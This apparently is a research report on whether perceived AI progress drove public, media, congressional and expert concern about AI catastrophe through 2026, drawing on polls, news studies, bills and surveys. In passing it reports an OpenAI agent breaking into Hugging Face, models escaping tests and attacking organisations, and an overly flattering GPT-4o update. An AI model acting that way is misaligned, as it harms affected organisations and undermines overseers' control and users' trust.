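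One person can hold several of these fears at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway near his home. He also brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which robots kill people.

Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Most people chose humans even though the incidents in the news that month had involved agents acting in ways their makers did not want. Quinnipiac had not asked this question before, so the 33% could be the result of those incidents or a fear that many Americans already had.

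## Did news coverage and voters' priorities move at the same times?

News coverage of AI multiplied soon after ChatGPT's launch, before polls recorded any rise in worry. Voters' priorities barely moved, then or later. In the midterm elections of November 2026, after a year of rapid progress and public warnings, AI came last among the reasons voters gave one polling firm for how they voted.

Attention is easier to track than worry, because researchers can count articles, searches and posts every day instead of waiting for the next poll. But these counts don't show how people feel, since someone who searches for "ChatGPT" may just want help with an essay.

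### The surge in news after ChatGPT

The most detailed study of news around the launch is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, among them the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles date from the six months on either side of November 30, 2022. The average rose from 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it, a little over sixfold. (The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which doesn't match these averages.)

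The increase began around the time of the launch, and Google searches for AI rose at the same time. General concern had not yet risen in Pew's December poll, so attention rose weeks or months before concern did.

Ryazanov and colleagues analysed what the articles said about AI using frame semantics, which treats a sentence as describing a type of situation with set roles. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, the word "warn" signals a warning, the artists are the speaker and the images are the topic. Software labelled the situations in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked out the sentences involving danger, risk, deception, weapons or crime. Two people also read 400 of the selected sentences, half from before the launch and half from after, to judge what part AI played in each.

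| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with any language of danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI was the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

The ranges in the last two rows are the two readers' separate results.

Coverage became more alarming, but the change in volume was much larger. Multiplying the first two rows gives the number of articles a month that contained language of danger:

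Before: 132 × 0.377 ≈ 50

After: 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377

If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the monthly number would still have reached about 317. So more than four-fifths of the increase came from growth in the number of articles about AI, and the rest from a change in their content.

Much of the new alarm was about specific abuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams. References to unspecified "AI risks" also became more common. Some may have been about human extinction, but a reader could just as easily have taken them to mean job losses or fake news.

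The sixfold figure may be too high, because Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles they collected date from before the launch. The site could have published very little about AI until then, or the search could have missed its older stories. But coverage roughly tripled even at BuzzFeed, where the increase was among the smallest, so it almost certainly did rise.

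### How much of the coverage was about catastrophe?

Existential risks, such as human extinction or losing control of AI, were a small part of news coverage of AI, at least until late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and collected using GDELT, a database that indexes online news from around the world. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks and sorted those harms into categories. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of these articles, compared with about 25% for economic risks and 18.5% for deception and manipulation.

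That works out at roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk, or one in every 36 articles about AI. The estimate is rough because GPT-4o's categories matched human judgments only moderately well. The researchers also failed to retrieve nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so the sample probably under-represents subscription newspapers. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%).

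Opinion writers in Sweden also concentrated on nearer dangers. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, but only 74 were really about AI. Three academics divided these between them and classified each by its core argument. They found that 31 concerned a short-term risk (a concrete problem here and now), 11 a long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence), and 32 no risk. From January 2023, the number of pieces on short-term risks grew quickly, while the number on long-term risks grew much less.

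Eleven articles are very few, and all of them are opinion pieces, not news reports. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of them, and no politician wrote any. With so few people in the country writing on the subject, coverage of catastrophe could rise because one academic decided to write more often, regardless of what the latest models could do.

### Did coverage of catastrophe follow releases, warnings or incidents?

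Nobody can yet say with confidence which kind of event produced the most stories about catastrophe. That would require counting such stories daily or weekly over several years and comparing the counts with a list of event dates chosen in advance. Allaham and colleagues give one total for 34 months. Ryazanov and colleagues compare two six-month periods, and their articles stop on May 31, 2023, so they combine coverage of GPT-4 and the pause letter and include almost none of the reaction to the extinction statement, released on May 30. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large studies of how people discuss AI are still fairly rare.

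The limited evidence links news coverage to both AI releases and politics. Xian and colleagues, as summarised by Bruinsma and colleagues, found that English-language coverage of generative AI, which produces text and images, spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. Stories about regulation and security rose at the same times. Ryazanov and colleagues found that warnings' share of the language about AI tripled after ChatGPT's launch, and that references to company chiefs, politicians and other leaders became more common. When prominent people spend the fortnight after a model's release warning about it, a count of articles shows a single peak, so the count can't separate the effect of the release from that of the warnings.

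Even less is known about how quickly these peaks faded. Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts a decline, but a study that ends in May 2023 stops too early to detect one. These studies also can't show whether the incidents of 2026 produced more stories about catastrophe than the pause letter did. Researchers could start with GDELT's records, which cover the period after 2023. Allaham and colleagues have already shown that a language model can pick out the relevant articles, though imperfectly.

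### Talk of catastrophe on Reddit

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a longer series. It analyses 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between December 1, 2022 and November 30, 2025. An algorithm sorted the posts into recurring topics without a preset list. A language model then checked every post against 86 of those topics, including one on societal collapse and existential threats.

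That topic accounted for 1.9% of posts in January 2023. Its share later fell, then rose to a lower peak of 1.3% in April 2025. The forum averaged about 125 posts a day, so 1.3% is fewer than two posts a day. The trend line from January 2023 to April 2025 fell by only 9%, a change that was not statistically significant after Dai and colleagues corrected for the number of topics they tested.

Predictions about AI's future fell much further, from 5.6% of posts in January 2023 to 1.7% in November 2025, although over a period seven months longer. Dai and colleagues think they fell because ChatGPT had become an ordinary product and users took further improvement for granted. If talk of catastrophe depended on excitement about what AI would do next, it should have fallen steeply too.

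The timing doesn't fit the idea that capability jumps drive posts about catastrophe either. Posts about jailbreaking, or getting a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, peaked in March 2023, the month of GPT-4 and the pause letter, but Dai and colleagues report no such peak for posts about catastrophe. Those peaked in April 2025, as did posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, AI consciousness and long poetic passages written by the chatbot. OpenAI withdrew an update that month because it made GPT-4o extremely flattering. Some of the posts about catastrophe may have come from people sharing dramatic conversations with the chatbot rather than from people newly frightened of AI.

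However, the method could easily have missed a short burst of fear. Dai and colleagues averaged the figures over 30 days and fitted straight lines that could bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. A panic lasting a few days would barely change the average, and a lasting change that began with a warning would look like the effect of the nearest release. The forum's users are also younger, more educated and more often male than the general public.

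The measure is the share of posts about catastrophe, so it can fall when posts about other subjects increase, even if just as many people are writing about catastrophe. This matters for the week after GPT-5's release, when the forum had about 700 posts a day and more than a quarter of them complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Attention surged at the start of the clearest lull in perceived progress on record, so the volume of posts or articles is a poor substitute for measuring it.

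### AI in voters' priorities

Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction are not much more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Of the 27% who thought so in The Argument's poll of May and June 2026, nearly all (25% of voters) left AI off their list of two top issues. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI on the list, out of the 6% who listed it. The share who listed AI was therefore

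among those who thought extinction likely: 2 / 27 ≈ 7%

among everyone else: (6 − 2) / 73 ≈ 5%

Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, roughly nine in ten people who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity considered at least two other issues more important.

Gallup uses a stricter test of salience. It asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, so nobody can pick AI simply because it is on a list. Between April and September 2026, AI had no category of its own in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, and the closest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1%. So AI stayed a minor priority during a year of fast progress. But the series can't show whether AI's salience changed slightly after particular events, because even a doubling from half a percent to one percent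 would be well within the margin of error.

Everyday worry about AI is more common. It rose between Rethink Priorities' 2023 and 2024 polls, but this did not make AI an issue that decides many votes. In the 2023 poll, 28% worried at least a fair amount about AI. The group did not ask about other problems that year, so it is hard to know whether that figure is low. Worry depended less on whether people expected AI to cause extinction than on whether they expected it to do more harm than good. The group suggested that people find losing a job easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and may think about it more because they can prepare for it.

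### The midterms of November 2026

Before the election, voters gave priority to issues other than AI. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy came first in Pew Research Center's polling. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports similar results from Gallup, with the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top. In an AP-NORC survey that did include AI, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of it, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

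PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

The lowest figure for AI comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a Newsweek webinar a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote", as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. This doesn't mean that AI had become less important since June, because The Argument let people pick two issues, while Cygnal asked voters why they had voted as they did.

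Buchanan's poll also asked which industries the new Democratic majority in Congress should crack down on. Respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So voters wanted action against the AI industry even though AI had not decided how they voted.

Voters were far more decisive when they could vote on data centres directly. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments. People are more likely to force a vote where opposition is already strong, so these places are not typical of the country. But opposition was also widespread elsewhere.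 In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their communities.

Few of these votes can have been about extinction, since the objections Mills describes were about electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, people also called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but we can't tell how much from a ballot measure.

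Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard a vaguer complaint from voters. He said they "felt like the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, but were not angry about any one thing AI had done. That is close to saying that perceived progress causes unease, but it is one adviser's impression. The unease he described was not about catastrophe and did not make AI a leading issue.

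### How concern can be wide but politically weak

People can tell a pollster that they worry about AI, prices, healthcare and war, but a question about priorities makes them rank those issues. Worry about AI can therefore rise without AI moving up the ranking, if worry about prices is already higher or rises as well. Voters didn't have to rank issues in the local ballot measures, so someone who cared far more about grocery prices could still vote against a data centre.

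More news coverage doesn't necessarily make an issue seem more important to the public. Bruinsma and colleagues describe Swedish research that found this effect over time, but not for issues that were low on the media's agenda. Even if AI coverage grew sixfold after ChatGPT, it may still have been too small a part of the news to have that effect.

Voters also need a reason to think their choice of candidate will affect AI. If they see no clear difference between the candidates, they have good reason to vote on something else, even if AI frightens them. In a New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026, Republicans had only a small lead as the party voters trusted more to handle AI (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on data centres. Leading the Future, a network of political groups with about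 $100 million in initial backing from technology investors and others, supported candidates from both parties.

Voters probably also worry less about AI risks that feel distant. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, argued that AI's dangers will stay theoretical for voters until they notice the effects in their own lives. His poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two he considered most exposed to AI. Data centres fit this pattern, because a building that may raise your electricity bill is easier to picture than an AI system that escapes human control.

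If Jain is right, AI could suddenly start to matter much more to voters. He compared it to abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights nationwide. He said polls had shown that overturning *Roe* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The comparison has limits, because the parties had taken opposite sides on abortion for decades and voters knew whom to blame. On AI, voters would first have to work out which party was responsible.

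## Did Congress pay attention when AI leapt ahead?

AI ranks low among voters' priorities, but lawmakers can act on problems that few voters rank highly, so perceived progress could still affect policy. Congress paid far more attention to AI after ChatGPT, but mostly to subjects other than catastrophe. Its interest in extinction and loss of control came in bursts, and the largest followed a warning from AI researchers in September 2026. The White House moved away from AI safety in early 2025, when the technology was improving quickly.

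### Counting attention

Congressional interest in AI was growing well before ChatGPT. Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), counted 173 bills in the 2019–20 Congress that focused on AI or mentioned it, along with 70 committee reports and 243 papers by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members. The total was more than three times that of the previous Congress.

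Growth then seems to have paused until ChatGPT arrived. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 136 mentions of AI in committee reports for 2023–24, up 83.8% from the previous Congress. That implies about 74 mentions in 2021–22, which is barely more than the 70 reports of 2019–20 if the two editions counted in the same way. ChatGPT came out five weeks before the 2021–22 Congress ended, so nearly all of the later rise came after its launch.

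The number of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in committee reports | About 74 in 2021–22, 136 in 2023–24 | Changes within a two-year Congress |
| Witnesses at AI hearings | 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 | What the witnesses talked about |
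| Federal AI bills proposed | 171 in 2023, 221 in 2024 | Whether a bill had any chance of passing |
| Federal AI bills passed | 4 in 2024 | AI provisions inside larger bills |
| Federal AI regulations | 25 in 2023, 59 in 2024, 58 in 2025 | Whether a rule tightened or loosened control |

These counts fit the claim that concern follows perceived progress well in 2023 but poorly afterwards. The number of bills rose by 29% in 2024, although measured progress had levelled off for the year to April and the press was reporting a slowdown by November. Members also tend to introduce fewer bills in the second year of a Congress, so the rise is more striking. But a bill can take many months to draft, so some 2024 bills may reflect the alarm of 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of witnesses fell by 22%, while the length of tasks the best models could complete grew from a few minutes to several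 hours.

Most of this activity wasn't about catastrophe. The 2026 Stanford edition sorts witnesses into 12 subjects, and catastrophic risk isn't one of them. General AI governance drew the most witnesses between 2017 and 2025 (113), followed by national security and defence (74). Testimony about extinction could fall under either heading. In the January edition of Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the only bill that had become law was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which targets intimate images shared without consent. The August edition includes bills on AI robocalls, the rights to a person's voice and likeness, and sexual deepfakes.

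Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, which is aimed directly at catastrophe, proposes funding research into how to detect and prevent "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" in AI systems. The yearly total counts it as one bill, the same as a robocall bill.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best before-and-after evidence on policymakers' opinions comes from surveys of county, city and township officials. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

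| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The margin of error for a change is about six points with samples of this size, so the rises of 18 and 20 points are far too large to be chance. Both parties moved in the same direction, as expected if the claim is true. The gap between them on regulation fell from 32 points to 16, partly because Democrats had less room to move.

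The survey has the same weakness as that year's public polls. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter came between the two waves, and the extinction statement appeared during the second. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences, but they think it reasonable to expect further jumps in support for regulation as AI advances. They did not ask about extinction. 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so their answers may reflect the opinions of well-informed citizens more than how governments would act.

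### The Senate's hearings and forums of 2023

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. The first was on May 16, 2023, two months after GPT-4's release and two weeks before the extinction statement. Blumenthal reminded OpenAI's Sam Altman that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

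In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the 15 hours of testimony from all six hearings. Eight of the 21 witnesses were technology company executives. She grouped what witnesses and senators said into themes and found that both groups shared three beliefs: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop its development, and American companies had to lead it so that American values would prevail.

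The second belief helps explain why alarm led to so little action. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Yet at the second hearing, where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were testifying, he said of the pause that they and other experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. These senators believed AI was advancing extremely fast, and some were frightened by it, but they concluded that the government could influence it only slightly.

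Leach was looking for industry influence and thinks that companies exaggerate what AI can do. She did not count how often anyone mentioned extinction, so her study doesn't show how much of the 15 hours concerned it. The topics of the hearings give a rough idea. The first three were about general rules for AI, and the next two covered journalism and election deepfakes. Former insiders at AI companies testified at the last, in September 2024.

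Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's leader, also organised three briefings for all senators and nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. One forum, in December 2023, was about doomsday scenarios.

### What happened to catastrophic-risk bills in 2024

None of the bills became law. By June, lawmakers and lobbyists were arguing over whether the government should license powerful models or let the courts hold companies liable for harm. An IBM executive quoted in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) favoured liability and did not expect legislation that year. Up to 100 IBM executives were in Washington then to meet lawmakers about AI.

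The most serious proposal came from a group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, and Jack Reed, a Democrat. In April 2024 they outlined federal oversight of the most advanced models, limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. They introduced it as a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, on December 19, in the middle of the first lull. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

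The bill's prospects were already poor in June, so the lull can't be why it failed. The lull also didn't stop the senators from introducing the bill, although they knew by then that it had no time to pass.

### The White House changed course while AI was improving

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced models to report on them to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, and signed another order three days later to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI.

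METR's time horizons were growing quickly at the time, so actual progress did not push the government towards caution.

Perceived progress is only a slightly better explanation. Trump revoked the order near the end of the weak lull, so the timing fits, but the Republican Party had promised to repeal it in its July 2024 platform, months before the press reported any slowdown. The change of president explains the date much better than news about AI does.

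A leap in AI can also make politicians want to speed up its development. DeepSeek released R1 on the day that Trump revoked Biden's order, and coverage of the model was largely about China catching up. A lawmaker who saw R1 as proof of rapid progress could easily have decided that competing with China mattered more than safety rules.

The count of federal regulations doesn't show the reversal at all, because it was 59 in Biden's last year and 58 in Trump's first.

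Republicans then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump tried again on December 11 with an executive order. According to Stanford HAI, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. It exempted child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI.

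Governors and lawmakers from both parties objected to the order, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It came about two weeks after the end of the lull that followed GPT-5. Any alarm in the White House about renewed progress had no visible effect on the policy.

### Catastrophe in Congress during 2025

Congress's interest in catastrophic AI risk varied more between hearings in 2025 than between jumps and lulls in AI progress. In May, Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The blogger Zvi wrote in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that he heard almost nothing about catastrophic risks and no mention of existential ones. He worries a great deal about those risks, so he was unlikely to miss any mention of them.

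Seven weeks later, on June 25, a House committee on competition with China held a very different session. In written testimony, Beall (2025) told members that the country was in two races, one with China and the other pitting "humanity against time and our own creation", by which he meant artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, who asked in response whether a country could lose control of its own systems, and Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of the committee.

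AI capabilities did not jump between the two hearings. The committees' different chairs and witnesses were enough to take the subject from almost absent to central.

On September 29, during the lull that followed GPT-5, Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced one of the toughest catastrophic-risk bills so far, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone who refused, or who released a model without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a permanent plan that covered existential risk.

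The bill is only weak evidence against the idea that lawmakers lose interest during a lull, because Hawley and Blumenthal had worked together on AI since 2023 and needed no new reason to act. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. In December, Congress did pass a defence act with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI.

### Releases, incidents and warnings in 2026

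| 2026 | Events in AI | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos but keeps it from the public | House members hold a roundtable on AI on April 16 |
| June | New models keep arriving | Executive order seeks early access to top models |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its agent broke into Hugging Face | Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra | Senator Bernie Sanders announces a ban on superintelligence |
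| September 8 | An Anthropic researcher who quit warns of extinction | Dozens of members call for action within days |
| September 29 | OpenAI's second training pause is under way | Trump and AI companies sign voluntary commitments |

Mythos is the best evidence that Congress pays attention when AI leaps ahead. Raw Story reported that lawmakers had paid little attention to AI since Schumer's briefings, until news of the model revived their interest. Anthropic's executives had said that Mythos was too powerful to release, so lawmakers, who could not try it themselves, were reacting to a company's warning as well as to an advance. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, describes the April roundtable, where the discussion turned to whether AI could destroy humanity. Members also raised chatbots in government offices, fake pornography, military systems that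 might refuse to kill, and energy use.

The executive branch changed direction in June. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

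No election or change of party can explain the turn, since Trump himself had revoked a reporting requirement 17 months earlier. The turn also came before the September warnings and before OpenAI disclosed most of that year's incidents, so more capable models are a plausible cause. But early access and export controls are national security tools, and in September WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reported that Trump was largely brushing off concerns about risks to human life.

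Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) dates both OpenAI's admission and Warner's bill to July 21. Warner's staff can't have written a testing framework in response to news that came out the same day, though the incident probably brought the bill more attention.

Lawmakers explain their interest in AI more by citing incidents than impressive releases. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote to the Speaker of the House to ask for hearings because models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Three of the cases involved Anthropic, which had failed to notice them for months. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also linked that autumn's proposals to cyber incidents and fears that developers were losing control.

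### Five days in September

The closest thing to a clean comparison between a release and a warning came in early September. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced his proposed ban the same day. He had already been calling for a pause, and he could not have planned a bill around a model that had just been released.

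Five days later Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees backed him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) dates the frenzy in Congress to that post. Dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a special committee on AI.

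Congress was away from Washington on both dates, so the recess doesn't explain why the warning got so much more reaction than the model. In his post, Coxon told lawmakers what people inside a leading company believed, but gave no new information about what AI could do. The reaction therefore fits the idea that elite cues drive concern. The comparison is imperfect, because Astra and a summer of incidents may have made members readier to believe him, and the same post might have gone unnoticed in the autumn of 2025.

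The warning did not persuade the senior Democrat on one House committee, who told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of those who made them. The lawmaker still supported a special committee, because it would save their staff from studying AI.

The alarm did not quickly lead to new laws either. The House had four more days in session before the election, and its Republican leaders planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Semafor reported that only one AI safety bill had a chance before 2027, a draft by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar with Cruz and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which was surprising from the chair of the May 2025 hearing. A week after Coxon's post, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress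 far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president who still opposed regulation.

Two weeks later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

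### How many members take catastrophe seriously?

Two people, ten months apart, have used AI to try to count the members of Congress who take AGI seriously. In January 2026, *What Washington says about AGI* (Roe, 2026) used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them. Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and the search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151.

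Members of Congress who believed AI was advancing rapidly did not all worry about its safety. By Roe's descriptions, 14 of the 21 members listed as taking AGI seriously showed at least some concern about safety, and ten of those were Democrats or Sanders. The other seven, six of them Republicans, were mainly concerned about falling behind China.

In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress who had made statements that took catastrophic risk seriously, about 30% of all members.

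The rise from about 20 to 162 is too large to ignore, but it isn't a reliable measure of change. Amram asked about catastrophic risk and Roe about AGI, they used different scales, and an election took place between the two counts. Amram checked the AI's grades for nearly all senators but less thoroughly for the House. A count of everyone who has ever made such a statement also can't fall during a lull unless members lose their seats. Making a statement takes little effort, and a member who posted one worried message in September counts the same as one who has worked on the subject for years.

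Members of Congress now divide by party on AI more than they did. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* classified the views of 256 members and found that they largely followed party lines, with most Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered Congress in 2023, said that much of the early bipartisanship had "ground to a halt". In 2023, local officials from the two parties had been moving closer together. Local officials and members of Congress do different jobs, but if the same advances had been driving both parties' views since then, the gap in Congress should not have opened.

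### The proposals waiting for the new Congress

In September many Democrats were already saying they would take up AI in 2027 if they won. They won both houses in November, shortly after AI had settled several famous problems in mathematics. The election gave them the power to act on concerns they had already voiced, so the mathematical results need not have changed their minds.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. After the election, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

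Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other major proposals members had put forward by December 4. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm others without being instructed to.

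Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. At the pace METR most recently estimated, the length of task that AI can handle would double five times in that time.

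## Did AI researchers and forecasters become more worried as AI improved?

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, AI researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than they had in 2022, but their estimates of the risk of extinction hardly changed. Researchers and experienced forecasters follow the technology closely and depend less on headlines than most people do, so if perceived progress drives worry about catastrophe, the effect should be easiest to see in them. In more recent panels, forecasters expect a bigger impact from AI, but there are no earlier figures for catastrophe to compare with.

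### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They repeated questions from the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Their survey is therefore a better test of whether worry grew as AI improved than the public polls of the time, none of which asked people how worried they were about extinction both before ChatGPT and after GPT-4.

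The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That was 13 years earlier than the 2060 date forecast in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by only one year.

The dates themselves are unreliable. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2116, almost 70 years later, though the two achievements are nearly the same. But that forecast had also moved earlier, from 2164. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 of them moved later.

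The estimates of risk were much steadier. "Disempowerment" in the table means that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 15.7% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Chance that failure to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | Median 10%, mean 20.5% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
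| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad, such as extinction | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 9% |

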